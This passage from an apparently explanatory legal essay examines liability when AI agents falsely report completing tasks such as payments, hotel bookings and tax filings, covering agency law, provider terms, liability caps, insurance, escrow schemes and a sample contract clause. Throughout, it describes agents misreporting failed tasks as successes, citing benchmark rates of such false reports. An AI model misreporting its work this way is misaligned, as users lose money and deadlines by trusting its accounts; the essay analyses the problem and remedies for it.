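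A principal can claim damages from an agent who breaks these duties. Sitkoff (2013), in *The Fiduciary Obligations of Financial Advisors*, describes damages that cover both losses and gains the principal missed. Such damages might cover the $5,000 in profit the manufacturer lost when its supplier stopped shipping.

The provider can owe these duties even though its program can't, because under § 3.05 any person can ordinarily act as an agent, and a company is a legal person. The dispute is over whether the provider ever agreed to act for the user.

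### Agent or toolmaker?

Providers' descriptions of their products support the user. Anthropic's consumer terms refer to software that can "take actions on your behalf", and Microsoft's Copilot terms use almost the same words. Acting on someone's behalf is part of the Restatement's definition of agency. A clause stating that the provider is not an agent doesn't settle the matter, because under § 1.02 the parties' label is not controlling. Sitkoff similarly notes that a financial adviser may be a client's agent under the common law, whatever the adviser's label under securities law.

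The user can also argue that the provider can see the bank's reply and the user can't. A duty to pass on information makes most sense when one side knows something the other can't easily find out.

The provider would answer that it sells a tool, and that a firm selling accounting software doesn't become its customers' bookkeeper. Nobody at the company knew about the invoice. The user chose the task, connected the bank account and may pay $20 a month for help with everything from recipes to tax returns. That price is weak evidence that the provider agreed to look after each customer's affairs.

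Agency would also impose duties of loyalty that fit AI providers badly. Section 8.04 forbids an agent from assisting the principal's competitors, but a provider may serve every manufacturer in the same industry. Section 8.05 forbids using the principal's confidential information for the agent's own purposes, but OpenAI and Anthropic may train models on consumers' conversations unless the consumers opt out. A principal can consent to such conduct, but under § 8.06 the agent must first disclose the material facts and deal fairly.

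These objections are good reasons not to treat every chatbot subscription as an agency relationship, but weaker reasons to excuse a false report. A company paid to provide a service must normally use reasonable care, and a court can find that this includes care in reporting the result. Sections 8.08 and 8.11 would then be useful evidence of what competent service involves, even if the provider owed no duty of loyalty.

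The user's argument is strongest against a company that sells a finished service, such as paying bills or filing returns. It is weaker against the provider of a general assistant, and very weak against a company that only supplied a model for the manufacturer to run on its own computers.

### The terms of three products

The provider will try to use its terms to limit any duty it owes. The table covers the US consumer terms in OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) and *Service terms* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), and Microsoft's Copilot terms (2025), which took effect in October 2025.

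| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Microsoft Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Users must not rely on output as their only source of facts | Users should not rely on outputs or actions without independently confirming them | Copilot can make mistakes, and users should check before acting |
| **Agent's actions** | The user is responsible and must supervise | The user is responsible | The user is "solely responsible" for actions and their consequences |
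| **Excluded losses** | Indirect and consequential loss, including lost profits | All damages, including direct ones, as far as the law allows | Governed by the separate Microsoft Services Agreement |
| **Cap on liability** | The greater of $100 or 12 months' fees for the service | The greater of $100 or six months' fees | Governed by the separate Microsoft Services Agreement |

Suppose the designer pays $20 a month for the assistant that never filed the tax return. The resulting penalty was $4,000. Under OpenAI's cap the designer could recover at most $240, and under Anthropic's at most $120. OpenAI could also argue that the penalty is a consequential loss, and if that argument succeeded, the designer would recover nothing.

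Clauses that make users responsible for an agent's actions are poorly suited to cases where the agent reports an action it never completed. OpenAI's terms for agent features make users responsible for "transactions made on your behalf", but here there was no transaction. The terms also require users to monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with the bank or payment company. A bank can't correct a payment it never received, although a user who watched the account would discover the problem sooner.

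The accuracy clauses are a more serious obstacle, because a user who agreed to confirm every output independently will find it harder to argue that they reasonably relied on one. But people buy an agent to avoid doing the task themselves, and checking a hotel booking can take as long as making it. Morgan Lewis finds such warnings less convincing when a company markets a "hands-free" assistant but its terms tell the traveller to verify every detail.

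Microsoft's terms also warned that Copilot was "for entertainment purposes only". According to TweakTown's *Microsoft's Copilot terms say it's for 'entertainment purposes only'*, the company called this wording a leftover from Copilot's days as a search companion and promised to change it. ConductAtlas' *Microsoft Copilot Terms of Service*, an archived copy from September 2026, forbids using Microsoft's AI services without appropriate human oversight for actions that may affect anyone's legal or financial position. This clause may matter more, because Microsoft could cite it against a user who let Copilot pay a large bill unsupervised.

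The terms can also make the user pay for someone else's loss. If the manufacturer's assistant falsely tells the supplier that it has sent the money, the supplier might sue the provider, and the provider's liability cap doesn't bind the supplier. All three companies' terms contain an indemnity that the provider could use to try to pass such a claim on to the user, though OpenAI's applies only to businesses and organisations.

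Businesses often have separate agreements, but these aren't necessarily more generous. OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for judging whether output is accurate. An archived version summarised in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* excludes consequential loss for both sides and limits recovery to the last 12 months' fees. A small firm that builds a bill-paying agent on OpenAI's models and promises its customers full compensation may therefore have to bear most of the cost itself.

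### When the terms fail

US courts enforce many liability caps, especially between businesses. A user has a few ways to attack one:

- **The user never agreed.** The provider must show that it gave reasonable notice of the terms and that the user accepted them. A box the user had to tick is much better evidence than a link at the bottom of a page.
- **The term is unconscionable.** Courts generally look for both an unfair bargaining process and an unreasonably one-sided result. A consumer who had to accept standard terms has a better argument than a company whose lawyers negotiated them.
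- **The provider made a specific promise.** If its order form guarantees that the agent will confirm every payment with the bank, a general statement that the service comes "as is" may not cancel that guarantee.
- **The provider did something worse than make a careless mistake.** Many states refuse to let a company limit its liability for fraud, wilful harm or gross negligence.

California law governs OpenAI's US consumer terms. Section 1668 of the state's Civil Code prevents a contract from excusing a party from liability for its own fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can't cap damages for wilful injury either, but that parties may still limit liability for an ordinary breach of contract.

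In New York's *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm monitoring company's dispatcher did not report alarm signals from a Manhattan skyscraper to the fire department. The state's highest court held that neither an exclusion of liability nor a cap on it would protect the company if it had been grossly negligent, meaning that it showed reckless indifference to others' rights. A provider might face the same argument if it knew its agent was inventing confirmations and rejected a cheap fix, but probably not if it made an honest mistake in its software.

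In Europe, unfair terms law gives consumers another way to challenge a cap. OpenAI has separate terms for European users. In its *Terms of use updates*, it commits to reasonable skill and care and acknowledges that consumers in the European Economic Area have a legal guarantee. Birhane (2026) examined the terms of six generative AI services from an EU consumer's perspective and still found new concerns about responsibility and liability.

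OpenAI's consumer terms require US users to arbitrate disputes and forbid class actions, but they allow individual claims in small claims court, which would suit the traveller's $720 hotel claim. New users can also opt out of arbitration within 30 days of creating an account.

### Why product liability rarely helps

Product liability makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. In the United States, the economic loss rule normally excludes purely financial losses. Some courts have begun to treat AI software as a product, including a federal court in Florida in a 2025 case against Character.AI over a teenager's death. That helps people who suffer physical harm, but not a business that lost a discount because an AI agent wrongly said a payment went through.

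The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) removes any doubt about software, which it expressly defines as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. But it compensates only individuals, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used exclusively for work
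- destruction or corruption of data that the person doesn't use professionally

A financial loss, such as wages lost after an injury, counts if it results from one of these. A late fee, a hotel bill or a tax penalty on its own does not count, so the three users in the main examples have no claim under the directive.

A false completion report could still fall within the directive. Suppose an assistant reports that it has ordered a patient's repeat prescription, but no medicine arrives and the patient becomes seriously ill. Or suppose it reports that it has backed up the family photographs, and the owner then wipes the laptop. The claimant would have to prove that the software was defective and caused the damage, and the provider might blame the owner for wiping the laptop without checking. If the claim succeeded, a cap in the provider's terms would not apply, because the directive forbids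 companies to limit this liability by contract.

A separate EU proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some fault-based claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

### Writing the contract

A business that buys an agent can avoid much of this uncertainty by agreeing in advance who pays. Morgan Lewis suggests defining which errors qualify for compensation, how the parties will verify them, how quickly the customer must report them and what the customer will receive. The most important term to define for false completion reports is "complete".

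| Task | Record that makes it complete | When the provider should check |
|---|---|---|
| Bank payment | The payer's bank shows an executed payment with a reference | The same day, early enough to try another method |
| Hotel booking | The hotel's system shows the reservation | Within 15 minutes |
| Tax return | The tax authority has accepted the return | Within 24 hours, and again before the time to fix a rejection runs out |

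The contract's definition of "completed" has to match the deadline the user is trying to meet. If a manufacturer's supplier must receive the money by Friday, evidence that the manufacturer's bank sent it isn't enough. The contract should either require confirmation from the supplier's bank or tell the agent to pay a day or two earlier.

The times in the table are suggestions. A check is useful only while the user can still act on a failure, so a fixed 24-hour wait would be far too long for an invoice due this afternoon. When the provider can't reach the record, the agent should report that the task is unconfirmed instead of guessing.

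A correction sent in the same chat may go unnoticed if the user has closed the window, so the contract should name a person to contact with corrections and give their telephone number. It should also bar the agent from repeating a payment unless the first one has definitely failed.

The parties then need to name each kind of loss and agree who bears it. If the contract only excludes "consequential loss", they may spend more arguing about whether a $180 late charge is consequential than the charge is worth. Late fees, lost discounts and replacement costs are fairly predictable, so a provider can price them. Lost profits can be enormous, and the provider usually can't tell which payments a valuable contract depends on. A sensible compromise is to exclude lost profits unless the customer declares in advance how much is at stake, as a sender declares the value of a parcel.

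The following sample is an invented starting point that a lawyer would need to adapt:

> 1. A task is Complete only when the Authoritative Record shows that it is. The Authoritative Record is the bank's ledger for a payment, the supplier's reservation system for a booking, and the authority's acceptance notice for a filing.
> 2. The Provider shall check the Authoritative Record within [30 minutes] of each attempt and before any deadline the Customer has stated. The Agent shall report a task as Complete only after that check. Until then it shall report the task as Unconfirmed.
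> 3. If the Provider learns that a report was wrong, it shall tell the Customer's named contact within [one hour]. It shall not repeat a payment without the Customer's approval.
> 4. The Provider shall pay the late fees, lost discounts, penalties and reasonable replacement costs that the Customer would have avoided if the report had been accurate, up to [$10,000] per task and [$100,000] per year. The general liability cap does not apply to these sums.
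> 5. The Provider shall pay lost profits only if, before the task began, the Customer stated the amount at risk and the Provider accepted it in writing.
> 6. The Customer shall notify the Provider within [five business days] of discovering a false report and take reasonable steps to limit the loss.
> 7. The Provider shall keep the Agent's logs for [12 months] and give the Customer the relevant entries within [five business days] of a request.

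Under this clause, the manufacturer would recover the $240 discount and the $180 late charge, because an accurate report on Wednesday would have left time to pay. It would recover the $5,000 profit only if it had declared that sum and the provider had accepted it.

The provider would probably object most to paragraph 2. Many hotels offer no way for software to search their reservations, so the provider would have to telephone or leave the booking unconfirmed. It would also resist the separate cap in paragraph 4, since the company that supplies its model may owe it only a refund of fees. It would want to exclude cases where the customer gave wrong details or ignored an accurate warning.

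The customer would object to paragraph 5 because staff may not know that leaving an ordinary invoice unpaid could end a supply contract, and they won't want to fill in a form for every payment. The customer might also complain that paragraph 4 covers only losses from the false report. If the agent first tried to pay ten minutes after the deadline, the customer would still bear the late fee. A customer that wants compensation for lateness too needs a separate promise that the agent will meet deadlines.

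For routine tasks, the contract could require the provider to pay a fixed sum, say $150, for each false report, without the customer having to prove a loss. US courts generally enforce such a sum if it is reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and isn't meant as a punishment. This saves both sides from arguing over small claims, but the customer gives up the chance to recover more when a false report about a small payment causes a large loss.

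### Insurance

A promise to compensate is worth little if the provider can't pay. The customer should ask what insurance the provider has, and which policy would cover an agent's false report that a task was completed.

General liability insurance mainly covers injury and property damage, so it would probably not pay for a lost discount even without an exclusion for AI. Errors and omissions insurance, a form of professional liability cover, fits better because it covers customers' financial losses from a faulty service. But these policies often exclude liability that the insured company took on only by contract. A provider that signs paragraph 4 without asking its insurer could be promising payments that its policy doesn't cover.

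Insurers have also been adding exclusions for AI. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies. Other insurers have started to cover AI losses. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI tools that perform worse than expected.

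The user's own insurance is even less likely to help. Crime policies cover theft, and cyber policies mostly cover attacks and system failures. After a false completion report, the money may still be in the user's account and every system may be running normally. The loss may also be smaller than the deductible. Insurance is more useful to a provider whose faulty update causes thousands of false reports in one night, if its policy treats them as one event with one deductible.

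### Holding the fee until someone checks

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which builds compensation into the transaction itself. Better models reduce the chance of failure, but "probability is not a guarantee," Wenyue Hua told Lichtenberg (2026) in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* Under the standard, a third party holds the agent's fee in escrow until an evaluator has verified the result. If the agent hasn't done the job, the user gets the fee back.

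For tasks where the agent handles the user's money, the standard adds optional insurance. An underwriter estimates the risk, charges the user a premium and may require the agent's provider to put up collateral. In the paper's example, an agent exchanges $10 for Canadian dollars. Its provider earns a $2 fee, the user pays a $0.20 premium and the provider deposits $1 as collateral. If the exchange fails in a way the policy covers, the user can claim up to the policy limit. To go ahead without cover, the user must explicitly accept the full risk.

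The design would give providers a direct financial reason to report honestly, because claiming success alone would not release their fee. That incentive depends largely on the evaluator, however, because the provider submits the evidence, such as a bank's receipt number. If the evaluator doesn't check that number with the bank, an invented receipt could release the fee.

The compensation also covers less than many users would need. Hua and colleagues treat tax filing as a task in which the user risks only the service fee, although their introduction mentions penalties and audits. Under that classification, the designer would get the fee back and still owe $4,000. The manufacturer's $12,000 never left its account, so insurance against losing that money would not cover the late charge. Under the standard, each agreement defines which losses are covered, so the parties could add late fees and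 penalties.

The researchers tested the insurance in a simulation of 5,000 transactions with invented failure rates averaging 15%. When the underwriter charged only its expected losses, users insured 44.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 61%, but the underwriter lost money. When it doubled the premium, users insured only 12.6% of transactions and their losses fell by 24%. These losses don't include the premiums users paid. The simulation also assumed that everyone learns the true outcome after each transaction, so it doesn't test what happens when nobody notices a false completion report.

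### What checking is worth

Suppose a company's agents handle 10,000 tasks a month, 2% of the tasks fail, and each false report costs a customer $150. The table uses the misreporting rates from *Failure-Transparent Agents* for agents given ordinary instructions and for agents given a format that makes them state their evidence.

| | Ordinary instructions | Status-and-evidence format |
|---|---|---|
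| Failed tasks per month | 200 | 200 |
| Share misreported as successes | 22.8% | 0.8% |
| Expected false reports | 45.6 | 1.6 |
| Expected loss | $6,840 | $240 |

The format saves $6,600 a month, or 66 cents a task. These figures are illustrative, because the benchmark deliberately included prompts that invite false reports, and the failure rate and the $150 are invented. The benchmark's 95% range for the improvement, 16.2 to 28 percentage points, would put the saving between $4,860 and $8,400 a month.

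This comparison resembles the negligence test in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), where Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant should take a precaution if it costs less than the probability of harm multiplied by the size of the loss. Here the expected loss is about 68 cents a task. If the new format costs one cent a task in extra computing, it would prevent $6,600 in losses a month for $100, and a court could easily find the company careless for not adopting it. Paying someone $5 a task to check the work by hand would cost $50,000 a month, which reasonable care would not normally require.

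The format doesn't help with failures the agent can't see, so it doesn't replace a check of the bank's records. If the agent couldn't see 50 of the 200 failures and reported them as successes, they would cost $7,500 a month, even if it reported the rest correctly. An automatic search of the bank's records would then be worth up to 75 cents a task.

If the new format made the agent wrongly report 1% of the 9,800 successful tasks as failures, and each false alarm took $5 of staff time to resolve, the company would spend $490 a month. That is far less than the format saves, though any duplicate payments would add to the cost.

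A provider could object that its competitors don't check either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand rejected a similar defence from the owner of two tugs that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and few owners supplied radios at the time. Hand held that an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

Reasonable care also depends on the stakes of the task. At the same rates, an invoice that could cost the manufacturer $5,420 carries an expected loss of about $25. A provider that knows this should be willing to pay someone $5 to call the bank, even though doing the same for every $150 risk would be wasteful. But if its terms limit what it owes the manufacturer to a few months' fees, the provider has little financial reason to make the call.
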